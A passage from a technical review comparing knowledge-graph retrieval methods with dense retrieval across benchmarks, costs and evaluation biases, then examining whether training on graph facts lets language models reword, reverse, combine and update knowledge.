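| MultiHop-RAG, inference | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| MultiHop-RAG, comparison | 57.6 | 60.6 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
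| MultiHop-RAG, time | 30.7 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 49.9 |
| MultiHop-RAG, unanswerable | 96.0 | 80.1 | 19.3 | 85.7 |
| NovelQA (questions about novels) | 57.1 | 53.0 | 39.2 | 56.5 |

Dense retrieval did best on questions about single facts. HippoRAG 2 did best on both sets of multi-hop questions, but by only about 3 points. The graph methods had a large advantage only on questions about time. They were worse at recognising questions that the articles could not answer, and global search got four in five of these wrong.

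A method that looked up only triples did far worse, with F-scores of 34.3 on Natural Questions and 25.0 on HotpotQA, partly because only about two thirds of the correct answer entities appeared in the extracted graphs.

Part of the graph methods' advantage comes from giving the model more to read. On MultiHop-RAG, local search added 9,770 tokens to the prompt, while dense retrieval added 3,631. Han and colleagues then had dense retrieval return enough extra passages to match local search's prompt length, this time with Llama 3.1 70B writing the answers. Dense retrieval's accuracy rose from 65.8 to 71.0 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for local search, so prompt length explains nearly all of the difference in overall accuracy. The researchers conclude that it cannot explain all the differences, and local search kept a 5-point lead on questions about time.

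A better graph, built by GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, made more difference. It raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy with local search to 75.1 percent but did not help the 8-billion-parameter model.

Dense retrieval and local search also failed on different questions. The smaller model answered 13.6 percent of the MultiHop-RAG questions correctly only with local search, and 11.6 percent only with dense retrieval. Giving the larger model both sets of results improved on the better single method by 6.4 percent, although the longer prompt may account for some of the gain.

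Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, argue that question sets such as HotpotQA are a poor test of graphs because most of their questions only require finding a few separate facts. Their benchmark has 4,076 questions about cancer treatment guidelines and little-known novels from before the 20th century. The questions range from single facts to creative tasks, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. The accuracy score depends mostly on whether an answer's statements agree with those in a reference answer, and partly on how similar the two answers are in meaning.

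| Type of question | Novels, dense retrieval | Novels, HippoRAG 2 | Novels, GraphRAG local | Medicine, dense retrieval | Medicine, HippoRAG 2 | Medicine, GraphRAG local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| Summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| Creative tasks | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |

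HippoRAG 2 has a larger lead here than in the earlier comparison, especially on reasoning about novels. But the benchmark may favour graph retrieval, because the researchers generated the questions from chains of triples in a graph that GPT-4.1 had extracted from the texts. Such questions suit a program that follows these chains. Even so, Microsoft's GraphRAG did worse than dense retrieval on every type of medical question.

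Xiang and colleagues also report that dense retrieval gets much worse as the collection grows, while HippoRAG 2 stays stable. Their evidence appears to contain a mistake, because the dense retrieval scores for the smallest collection of novels are identical to those for the medical texts. If we substitute the scores on novels from the main results, dense retrieval's accuracy on complex reasoning does not decline, going from 42.9 percent with 56,000 tokens of text to 43.2 percent with 1.1 million.

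### How the judge can decide the result

A text has no single correct summary, so researchers often have a language model compare two summaries and choose the better one. Edge and colleagues used this method and found GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than those from ordinary retrieval.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* how unreliable such judgements can be. They compared two sets of answers from the same graph method, LightRAG. The result should have been a tie, but the judge favoured whichever answer came first, and the win rates could differ by more than 30 points. Judges also preferred longer answers and sometimes changed their verdict when they repeated a comparison.

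Under the usual procedure, LightRAG beat ordinary retrieval by 72 to 28 percent, but the judge always saw its answers first, and they were usually longer. Zeng and colleagues then showed the judge the answers in both orders, lengthened the shorter answer to match the longer one, and repeated the comparison several times. With these changes, ordinary retrieval came out slightly ahead of LightRAG. Another graph method, FastGraphRAG, still beat ordinary retrieval, but by less than 10 points. These corrected results are approximate because a lengthened answer is no longer exactly what the system wrote.

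The questions can be unsuitable too. Researchers often have a language model write them from a brief description of the documents. For a Harry Potter novel, this produced a question about quantitative methods for predicting box office success, which no search of the novel could answer.

Han and colleagues found the same effect of order with summaries of meeting transcripts. GPT-4o rated local search more comprehensive than dense retrieval in 97 percent of cases with the summaries in one order and 12 percent with them in the other. The newer GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order, at 44 and 12 percent. Averaged over both orders, GPT-5.4 rated global search more comprehensive than dense retrieval in 3 percent of cases, but more diverse in 57 percent.

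This suggests that GraphRAG's advantage on broad questions doesn't extend to more specific summaries. It doesn't refute the finding of Edge and colleagues, because they asked about the themes of a whole collection, while most of the questions about the meetings concerned particular people or events.

Measures that don't use a judge have their own biases. On the meetings, dense retrieval scored 6.3 and global search 3.2 on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of consecutive words that a summary shares with a human-written one. Summaries that keep the details and wording of the source score higher on ROUGE-2, so it favours methods that retrieve original passages. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. On summaries of novels in Xiang and colleagues' benchmark, HippoRAG 2 scored higher than dense retrieval for accuracy, but its answers covered only 70.8 percent of the required evidence, compared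 with 83.6 percent for dense retrieval.

### Several searches per question

A model that can search repeatedly may not need a graph to make connections. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dense retrieval and five graph methods, including HippoRAG 2 and Microsoft's GraphRAG. Each search returned the top five results, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, wrote the answers.

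They tried two agents that needed no further training. Search-o1 decides when to search as it reasons, and GraphSearch first breaks the question into smaller ones. They also trained agents with reinforcement learning on 5,000 sampled questions, rewarding right answers in the correct format. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the right answer. The graph columns show the best of the five methods on each test, so they somewhat overstate how well a graph method chosen in advance would do.

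| Way of searching | HotpotQA, dense | HotpotQA, graph | MuSiQue, dense | MuSiQue, graph | Natural Questions, dense | Natural Questions, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 19.0 | 46.7 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 48.3 |
| Search-o1 | 33.8 | 42.8 | 12.6 | 32.4 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| GraphSearch | 38.2 | 58.6 | 13.3 | 55.3 | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.8 | 53.4 | 14.4 | 40.8 | 48.7 | 46.7 |

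Fan and colleagues conclude that agentic search narrows the gap between ordinary and graph retrieval, but that graphs remain better for multi-hop questions. Averaged over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a third multi-hop dataset, the graph methods led by 27.2 points with a single search. Their lead fell to 21.6 points with Search-o1 and 25.6 with reinforcement learning, but rose to 31.6 with GraphSearch.

However, the methods searched different text. Dense retrieval searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graph methods searched graphs built only from the passages supplied with the test questions. In HotpotQA, those passages include the ones that contain the answer. The graph methods therefore had a far smaller and more relevant collection to search, which is an advantage even when every method returns the same number of results. In Han and colleagues' study, where all methods used the same documents,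 the best graph method led by only 3 points on HotpotQA.

The large gaps in the table are therefore weak evidence about whether graphs help. The study is more useful for choosing a graph method, since all five methods used the same passages. HippoRAG 2 was the best or close to the best on nearly every test with the two untrained agents.

The results also depend on the scoring, because a long response has more chances to contain the right answer. The graph's lead on HotpotQA with reinforcement learning was 6 points instead of 18 when measured by F-score, which penalises extra words. With GraphSearch, dense retrieval had a slightly higher F-score, though both scores were around 6 because the responses were so long.

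Han and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, though with an older form of repeated search. They let every method alternate between reasoning and retrieval over the same articles on MultiHop-RAG. All generally improved, and most graph methods stayed ahead of dense retrieval. One exception was GraphRAG's local search, which became much worse at recognising unanswerable questions.

### Curated facts, with and without a graph

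In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) tested a curated graph and an extracted one on the same medical questions. Their source, STaRK-Prime, has text descriptions of about 129,000 entities, such as genes, drugs and diseases. It also has 8.1 million relations from PrimeKG, a medical knowledge graph. A typical question asks for a gene that matches several conditions at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, chose the answers.

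The researchers compared nine set-ups, seven of which appear below. The figures are percentages. The last column gives the average share of a question's correct entities that were among the first 20 the model selected.

| What the model could use | First answer right | Right answer in first five | Correct entities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions | 61.5 | 75.2 | 61.2 |
| Descriptions with each entity's direct relations added | 69.7 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
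| Curated graph only | 13.8 | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| Descriptions and a graph extracted from them | 56.0 | 69.7 | 56.3 |
| Descriptions and the curated graph | 64.2 | 78.0 | 63.5 |
| Agent searching the descriptions | 68.8 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| Agent searching the descriptions and the curated graph | 60.6 | 78.9 | 71.3 |

Adding the extracted graph lowered the scores, while adding curated facts raised them. This makes sense if an extracted graph mostly repeats the text, with some errors, and a curated graph supplies facts that the text lacks. But the curated facts helped most when the researchers wrote each entity's relations at the end of its description and used ordinary search. Following links through the graph helped less, perhaps because it produced long lists of triples in which the model overlooked the answer.

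The agent whose only tool was text search found more correct entities than any other set-up in the table. Text with added relations scored slightly higher on first answers, although Chen and colleagues describe the text-search agent's results as superior "across the board". Almost all the scores are multiples of 1/109, so the test probably had about 109 questions, and this difference amounts to one question.

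Giving the agent access to the curated graph as well made it perform worse at first, probably because the results filled up its prompt. The researchers then removed repeated material and allowed longer lists of graph paths. The share of correct first answers rose from 60.6 to 64.2 percent, and the share of correct entities found rose to 80.4 percent, which was higher than for the agent that searched only text.

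Retrieving more material did not reliably improve the answers. In one version with the curated graph, the retrieved material contained 83.5 percent of the correct entities, but the model selected only 47.9 percent. On average, the entities it selected appeared about a tenth of the way through the retrieved text, while those it missed appeared more than a third of the way through.

### What a graph costs to build

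Fan and colleagues measured the time and cost of building each graph with GPT-4o mini. The table gives both per million tokens of source text, along with the average number of tokens each search returned.

| Method | Hours | Dollars | Tokens returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG | 0.68 | 0 | 4,600 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1.19 | 2.85 | 3,229 |
| HyperGraphRAG | 1.37 | 3.93 | 1,680 |
| RAPTOR | 1.70 | 6.38 | 814 |
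| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 1.72 | 13.19 | 22,160 |

LinearRAG has no model fees because it links entities without extracting the relations between them. RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries instead of a graph of entities. At these rates, indexing 3 billion tokens, about the amount of Wikipedia text used to train the Limited Memory Language Models, would cost around $8,600 with HippoRAG 2 and around $40,000 with Microsoft's GraphRAG.

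The price of building a graph depends heavily on the model that extracts it. *RAGU* (2026), which presents a graph method with its own small extraction model, estimates that indexing 100,000 documents costs about 10,000 dollars with Microsoft's GraphRAG and GPT-4o, and about 100 dollars with a small model on rented processors. But a cheap extractor may build a worse graph, and Han and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model gained 4 points from a better graph.

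The time needed to build a graph can be as much of an obstacle as the money. *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) estimates that extracting graphs for HippoRAG 2 and another method from the full document collection of BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, could take several weeks on eight data-centre processors. The researchers therefore tested graph methods only on a reduced collection. Their own search method, SCI, answered 93 percent of the questions correctly on the full collection and cost less than agents using three graph methods did on the reduced one.

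A graph can pay for itself if it shortens the prompt for each question. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) gives enough figures for an example. Extracting the graph cost 72.26 euros, and the average prompt contained 875 tokens of retrieved material with the graph and 2,814 with ordinary retrieval. Suppose the answering model costs 2.50 euros per million input tokens. The graph then pays for itself after

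72.26 / [(2,814 − 875) × 2.50 / 1,000,000] ≈ 14,900 questions

With a model at a tenth of that price, it would take 149,000. The calculation leaves out nearly three hours of training the network that processes the graph. It also assumes that the documents never change and that both methods answer equally well.

Many graph methods never recover the tokens spent building the graph, because they also use more tokens on each question, so only better answers can justify using them. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on novels, the average prompt had 879 tokens with dense retrieval, 1,008 with HippoRAG 2 and 38,707 with GraphRAG's local search. On LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, HippoRAG 2 used 17.4 million tokens in total and dense retrieval used 4.9 million. Han and colleagues measured overall scores of 52.5 percent for HippoRAG 2 and 51.1 percent for dense retrieval.

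*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) presents EffiRAG, a graph method designed to keep costs low. On 120 questions, a language model judged EffiRAG's answers better overall than those of ordinary retrieval. Ordinary retrieval scored 0.32, where 0.5 would be a tie and each split verdict counted as half a point. However, ordinary retrieval cost less than EffiRAG.

A graph can pay for itself if it replaces an agent that searches many times. In Chen and colleagues' study, the text-searching agent used about 237,000 tokens per question, while the curated-graph version that used the fewest tokens needed 23,000. At 2.50 euros per million tokens, that saves about 0.54 euros per question, enough to recover the cost of a 72.26-euro graph after roughly 135 questions. But the graph version's first answer was right less often, for 63.3 percent of questions against the agent's 68.8 percent.

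### As models get better at searching

A better search agent should need an extracted graph less, since everything in the graph is also in the text. The evidence is mixed. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the graph methods' average lead shrank from 14.7 to 9.8 points when the agent trained with reinforcement learning grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. With Search-o1, the average lead shrank only from 7.8 to 7.2 points when the model grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the lead on MuSiQue increased. Differences between the text collections also affect these figures.

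Larger models may also be better at using what a graph search returns. With one search per question, HippoRAG 2 beat dense retrieval on Xiang and colleagues' medical questions by 1 point with a 3-billion-parameter model and by almost 5 points with a 14-billion-parameter one.

All of these models are far behind current ones. Chenene and colleagues tested newer models on Wikidata, but without a text search for comparison. None of the four main comparisons tests a leading model from 2026 both with and without a graph, using the same documents and token budget and allowing several rounds of searching each time. They also don't report how many questions the models could answer from memory, which matters for familiar question sets such as HotpotQA.

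A curated graph should stay useful longer, because better searching cannot find a fact that the text lacks. The results on STaRK-Prime suggest that writing such facts into the documents may work better than having a model search the graph. But Chen and colleagues gave their agent only the original descriptions, so nobody knows how well it would have done with the relations added. Testing that combination would take little work, because it needs no graph search.

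It is also unclear whether graph retrieval works better for questions about an entire collection. An agent that searches for passages can't easily tell whether it has missed a major theme, whereas GraphRAG's reports cover everything its extractor found. The agentic comparisons used questions with short answers or lists of entities, so they did not test this.

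## Whether training on a graph's facts produces understanding or recall

Retrieval supplies a fact as text, but a model trained on the fact has to recall it from its weights, and may succeed only when a question resembles the training text. Petroni and colleagues raised this concern in 2019, when they counted a model as knowing a triple if it could fill in the missing object.

"Understanding" is too vague to measure, but four narrower abilities can be measured in its place. Suppose a model has trained on (Dante Alighieri, place of birth, Florence), written as "Dante Alighieri was born in Florence".

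| Check | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New words | In which city did Dante's life begin? | Florence |
| Reverse | Which famous medieval poet came from Florence? | Dante |
| Combination | Which region's capital is Dante's birthplace? | Tuscany |
| Change | The same question, after an update that moves his birth to Bologna | Emilia-Romagna |

The last check has a second half. After the update, the model should still name Gemma Donati as Dante's wife.

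The real Dante is a poor test case, because many web pages state the first three answers outright and a model may have memorised them. Most of the experiments below use invented people or random graphs, so researchers know exactly what the model was trained on.

### Restating a fact in new words

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a date and city of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the biographies. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

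When trained on one biography per person, the models could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Training on five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, raised accuracy to 96.6 percent.

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time until it reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had evidently linked the employer to the combination of earlier details, such as the birth date, city and university, rather than to the person. A question that gives only the name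 lacks those cues. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

The order of the sentences mattered as well as their wording. Accuracy was 41 percent with five reworded biographies that kept the sentences in a fixed order, and 70 percent with five shuffled copies of the same six sentences. Models trained on single biographies could partly retrieve only the date of birth, at 33 percent, which was always the first attribute after the name.

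This is fairly encouraging for text made from graphs, because a triple always names its subject, while most sentences in these biographies began with a pronoun. When Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the full name in every sentence of a single biography, the classifier's early accuracy in predicting the employer rose from about 2 percent to more than 50 percent.

A later result makes rote learning look less harmful. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise invented facts in which a meaningless symbol replaced the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes, the model correctly answered 36 percent of ordinary questions about these facts. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the facts, using a single wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and accuracy rose to 76 percent on wordings it had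 not seen. More memorisation before fine-tuning also led to better answers afterwards. For facts about authors, accuracy after fine-tuning was 35 percent with 3 passes of memorising and 98 percent with 10.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In Wu and colleagues' strings, the subject is right next to the object, so the model has little else to associate the fact with. Their model had also already learned English, and it was trained on only 100 facts per relation. Once a model has associated a fact with the right name, it seems to need little further training to express the fact in new ways.

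Including questions during pretraining also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the pretraining text, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6 percent, even with only one biography per person.

### Answering in reverse

Rewording a fact in the training data does not help a model answer questions that reverse the fact's order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. The largest model supplied the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When it was trained on other facts with the name first and then given one of their descriptions, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

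The researchers found a similar pattern in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time. When asked for the child of the named parent, it succeeded in only 33 percent of cases, even though the researchers asked ten times and counted a single right answer as a success. These figures are less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI also replaced the tested model long ago.

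Probability theory shows what the model would have to do. If s stands for any person the model has read about, then

P(Dante | Florence) = P(Florence | Dante) P(Dante) / Σₛ P(Florence | s) P(s)

Sentences that name a person before Florence teach a model how strongly each person's name predicts Florence. To name the person when given Florence, the model would have to compare those predictions for everyone it has read about. A graph database gets the equivalent result by following the link backwards. A model that writes from left to right has no obvious way to do this, so in practice it must learn to get from Florence to the person from text in which Florence comes first.

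In a second part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) gave their models all six attributes of a person and asked only for the first name. When the name came first in the training biographies, accuracy was close to zero, no matter how varied the biographies were. Accuracy improved only when the name came after some of the attributes.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested whether models fail to reverse facts because they don't know that "son" is the opposite of "father". They trained small models from scratch on sentences generated from graphs of invented families. For 500 families, the text gave each relationship in one direction only, for example "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the opposite relation but keeps A before B, and the best models answered more than 95 percent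 of such questions correctly. They did far worse on questions that put B before A. The drop was about the same for relations such as "friend", which have no separate opposite to learn, so the order of the names must be the main cause. A diffusion model, which does not write from left to right, did almost equally well with either order.

Remedies exist, and most of them expose the model to both orders:

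- For people's jobs, Zhu and colleagues included sentences in both orders, and the gap between forward and reverse questions almost disappeared.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text twice, the second time backwards but with names and other chosen phrases left intact. With the same total computation as ordinary training, this gave far better results on reversed questions.
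- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces the problem partly to the training objective. On one reversal test, GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80 percent where Llama scored zero. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

A graph makes the first remedy easy, since a program can verbalise each triple twice, as "Dante Alighieri was born in Florence" and "Florence is the birthplace of Dante Alighieri". This doubles the amount of text. Reversing only some of the facts is unlikely to be enough, because Berglund and colleagues trained their model on some facts in both orders and it did not learn to reverse the others. A corpus such as KELM, which groups triples by subject, probably teaches mostly one direction.

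### Combining facts

In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models combined learned facts more accurately when they wrote out their steps. The models could already state nearly everyone's date of birth, and were fine-tuned to answer whether a person was born in an even month. After 10,000 examples, they were right about 76 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. Models that first wrote down the month reached 94 percent. Comparing two people's university subjects on an arbitrary ranking was harder without this step. With 50,000 people in the training set, accuracy was 54 percent, compared with over 99 percent when the models wrote down the subjects first.

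Current models routinely write out their reasoning, so failures of this kind matter less in practice than they did in 2023. But writing out a step puts the stored fact into the prompt, so it does not show whether a model can join facts inside its weights. Researchers have studied that question mostly with small models and artificial graphs.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, made a random graph of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. They trained an eight-layer model on all 40,000 triples and on several times as many two-hop facts. An everyday example of a two-hop fact is that Barack's wife was born in 1964, which follows from who his wife is and when she was born. They then tested the model on two-hop facts left out of training.

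After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised the training set but answered at most 9.2 percent of the test questions correctly. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its test accuracy was almost perfect. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. It came sooner when the training set had more two-hop facts for each single fact, and at a ratio of 18 to one it needed hardly any extra training. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference.

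The researchers excluded 5 percent of the triples from all the two-hop training examples. The model learned these triples individually, but after 2 million steps it still could not join any two of them.

An analysis of the model's layers suggests why. The lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the intermediate entity, and the upper layers looked up the second fact. To use a fact in either step, the model therefore had to store it twice, and nothing in training led it to store a copy in the upper layers unless some example used that fact as a second step. Questions that compare two entities did not have this problem, because the model looked up both facts in parallel in the lower layers. It could compare entities even when it had seen their facts only individually.

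This fits the SKILL experiment, in which a model memorised film facts but barely improved at combining them. It had trained only on single triples, and Wang, Yue and colleagues never saw a model combine facts under that condition, so more passes over the triples would probably not have helped. Exercises made from paths through a graph, like the Princeton group's, do use facts as second and third steps, but the models trained on them also write out their reasoning.

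Longer chains need much more data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), which also trains GPT-2-style models on synthetic facts, reports that the required training data grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

### Learning the rules of a graph

A model might also learn a rule from many examples and use it to fill in missing links. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models only on the triples of incomplete graphs. Their synthetic graphs followed hidden rules, similar to the rule that a father's father is a grandfather, and they tested the models on missing triples that the rules implied. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, many of the unseen facts did not follow from anything in the model's training data.

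The models did learn to infer missing links, and the largest were not necessarily the best. On each graph there was a smallest size that reached the lowest test error, and bigger models could match it but tended to overfit when they trained for long. The researchers relate this size to a measure of how hard the graph is to search:

H = N (log₂ λ + R)

N is the number of entities, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities link to which. The logarithm of λ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which entity the most unpredictable random walk on the graph will visit next. R is the corresponding uncertainty about which relation the walk will follow.

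In a graph of 10,000 entities, where each entity has eight links with eight different relations, λ is 8 and log₂ λ is 3. R is also 3, so H is 60,000 bits. Across the synthetic graphs, each additional bit required about 124 more parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. The example graph would therefore need about 7.4 million parameters, ignoring the constant in the fitted line. The 0.008 figure is far below the 2 bits per parameter that other researchers estimated for storage, but the two measure different kinds of information, so their ratio does not show how much harder reasoning is than recall.

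The test was rather easy, with one right answer and nine random entities as alternatives. If a question asks for a place, a model can rule out every person without following any rule. The finding that long training harms larger models is also hard to reconcile with grokking. The main runs lasted 10,000 steps, fewer than the model of Wang, Yue and colleagues needed just to memorise its training set, so training may have ended for some of these models before a late improvement could begin. Differences in the data and training settings make this hard to judge.

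Zhu and colleagues tested how many families a model must be trained on before it can apply a rule about family relationships to a new family. They described an unfamiliar family in the prompt, for example "A is the father of B", and had the model complete "B is the son of". Their standard 12-layer model almost always failed after training on 2,000 families. After 10,000, it was right at least 95 percent of the time, provided the training text described each family in ten versions. With only one version, accuracy was 13.5 percent for pairs such as father and son. A GPT-2 model pretrained on web text was still below 40 percent after 30,000 families and reached 99 percent after 50,000. The rule for grandfathers took more families to learn, with accuracy near zero after 50,000 and 47.6 percent after 100,000.

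These results are weaker evidence of logic than they look. The father-and-son prompt contains only two names, so a model can complete it by copying the other name, whatever the relation. The researchers acknowledge this kind of shortcut and ran most experiments only once. They also found that learning rules and remembering facts can compete. As the number of training families rose to 200,000, the model became good at applying rules to new families but correctly answered fewer than 5 percent of the inference questions about the 500 families it was meant to remember. Deeper models did much better on these questions, which suggests that the shallower model lacked capacity.

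### Changing related answers

If someone changes Dante's birthplace in a graph, every answer that a program derives from it changes too. Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata in 2023 to test whether changing a fact in a language model has the same effect. It has about 5,000 changes to single facts, with questions about other facts that should change or stay the same. If an edit gives a man another son, for instance, the model's answers about the man's daughter should include the new brother.

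The tested methods for editing a model's weights did not consistently change related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

The grokking experiment suggests a reason, although Wang, Yue and colleagues did not edit their models. Early in training, their model had memorised two-hop facts as separate items. A model in that state would store "Dante's birthplace is the capital of Tuscany" separately from "Dante was born in Florence", so changing the second would not change the first. Even after grokking, the model kept one copy of a fact to use as a first step and another to use as a second step, so an edit to one copy could miss the other. Because of the reversal curse, the old fact may also survive in whatever the model learned from sentences that begin with Florence.

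A developer could instead use the graph to find the consequences of a change and write training text about each one. In a graph where every entity has 20 outgoing and 20 incoming links, one changed triple affects about 40 two-hop facts and 1,200 three-hop facts. Writing that much text is manageable for an occasional correction but not for a graph that volunteers edit all day. RippleEdits tested targeted edits to models of its time, so its results don't show how well continued pretraining on varied text about a change would work.

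### The same world with invented names

Tests on real facts cannot easily separate reasoning from memory. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two collections of documents made from the same 161,000 Wikidata facts. One uses the real names. The other changes them, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, and it shifts all dates by the same amount. The sentences are otherwise identical, so a question takes the same reasoning in both collections, but remembered facts help only in the one with real names.

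A language model first wrote each document with the invented names, such as Caleb Ardent, so that it could not add facts it had memorized about the real ones. The real names were then put back.

The researchers asked 1,200 multi-hop questions about each world. They call the difference in scores the knowledge advantage gap:

gap = score with real names − score with invented names

The table gives F-scores for two models. In the third row, the models alternated between reasoning and searching. In the last row, they received ten documents, including the two to four necessary ones, and the rest were irrelevant.

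| What the model could use | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Repeated search | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Necessary documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

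A single search raised all the scores but widened the gap. Repeated searching narrowed it by about a quarter for GPT-5-mini and by more than half for Gemini. With the right documents in the prompt, the gap disappeared, and the models did slightly better with the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts about real people interfere with a model's use of the documents in its prompt.

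The remaining gap seems to come largely from finding the documents. In the single-search test with GPT-5-mini, the HippoRAG 2 search system placed 56 percent of the necessary documents in its top five for the real world and 45 percent for the invented one. That 11-point difference looks too small to explain the whole 25-point gap. When the names are real, the model can probably also supply facts from memory if a document is missing.

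In a second task, the models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When GPT-5-mini was given only the links, it reached the target in 51 percent of cases with real names and 20 percent with invented ones. With the full text of each page, it succeeded in 52 and 31 percent of cases. The gap persisted here even though both versions had the same text, because knowing that Ghent is in Belgium helps a model guess which link leads towards Brussels.

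### Usable knowledge or facts in view

Some researchers think that varied data and longer training turn facts into usable knowledge. They can point to the reworded biographies, to the finding that training on text in both orders removes the reversal gap, and to grokking. Wang, Yue and colleagues directly compared training on facts with putting them in a prompt. The task was to compare two entities by working through a large web of other comparisons. With thousands of facts in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 11 and 37 percent, where guessing would score 33 percent. A small model that was trained on the facts long after it had memorised them scored 99.3 percent. However, OpenAI and Google have since replaced both large models, and the small one was trained only for this task.

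Others think that models reason well only over facts in their context. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact that was in its prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li's models compared stored facts reliably only after writing them out, and in RippleEdits, putting a new fact in the prompt worked best. Most recently, SynthWorlds found that GPT-5-mini, when given the right documents, scored 90.1 on a world it had never seen.

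The evidence fits a position between understanding and recall. In most of the successful experiments, the training text already used facts in the way the test required, by rewording them, reversing them or joining them to others. With enough such examples, a model can also join two facts it has never seen together, but apparently only if each has played the same part in other examples. Comparison is an exception, because a model could compare facts it had seen only on their own. None of the experiments suggests that reading one sentence about Dante many times is enough for a model to pass all four checks.

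The disagreement matters less in everyday use when a model writes out its reasoning. A model that writes "Dante was born in Florence" before it names the region only needs to recall each fact in turn. Writing out the steps does not help with a reverse question, where the model cannot produce the first step, or after an update if the model still gives the old birthplace.

SynthWorlds could provide a fairer test of the two views if researchers also trained a large current model on its invented world. They would state some facts in a single sentence each and others in many wordings, in both orders and as steps in longer chains. The trained model would then answer the multi-hop questions without documents, once directly and once with written reasoning, while an untrained copy answered them with the documents in its prompt. The researchers should count only questions whose individual facts the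 trained model can state, because otherwise a gap in memory would look like a failure to reason. They would then change some facts and train on the new versions.

If the trained model matched the copy with documents on reversals and combinations that its training text never contained, the first view would be right. If it did so only with written reasoning, it could use its stored facts, but only after writing them out. If it succeeded only on the kinds of question its training text had covered for each fact, a developer would have to add training text for every use of every fact, and lookup would take less work for most of a large graph.
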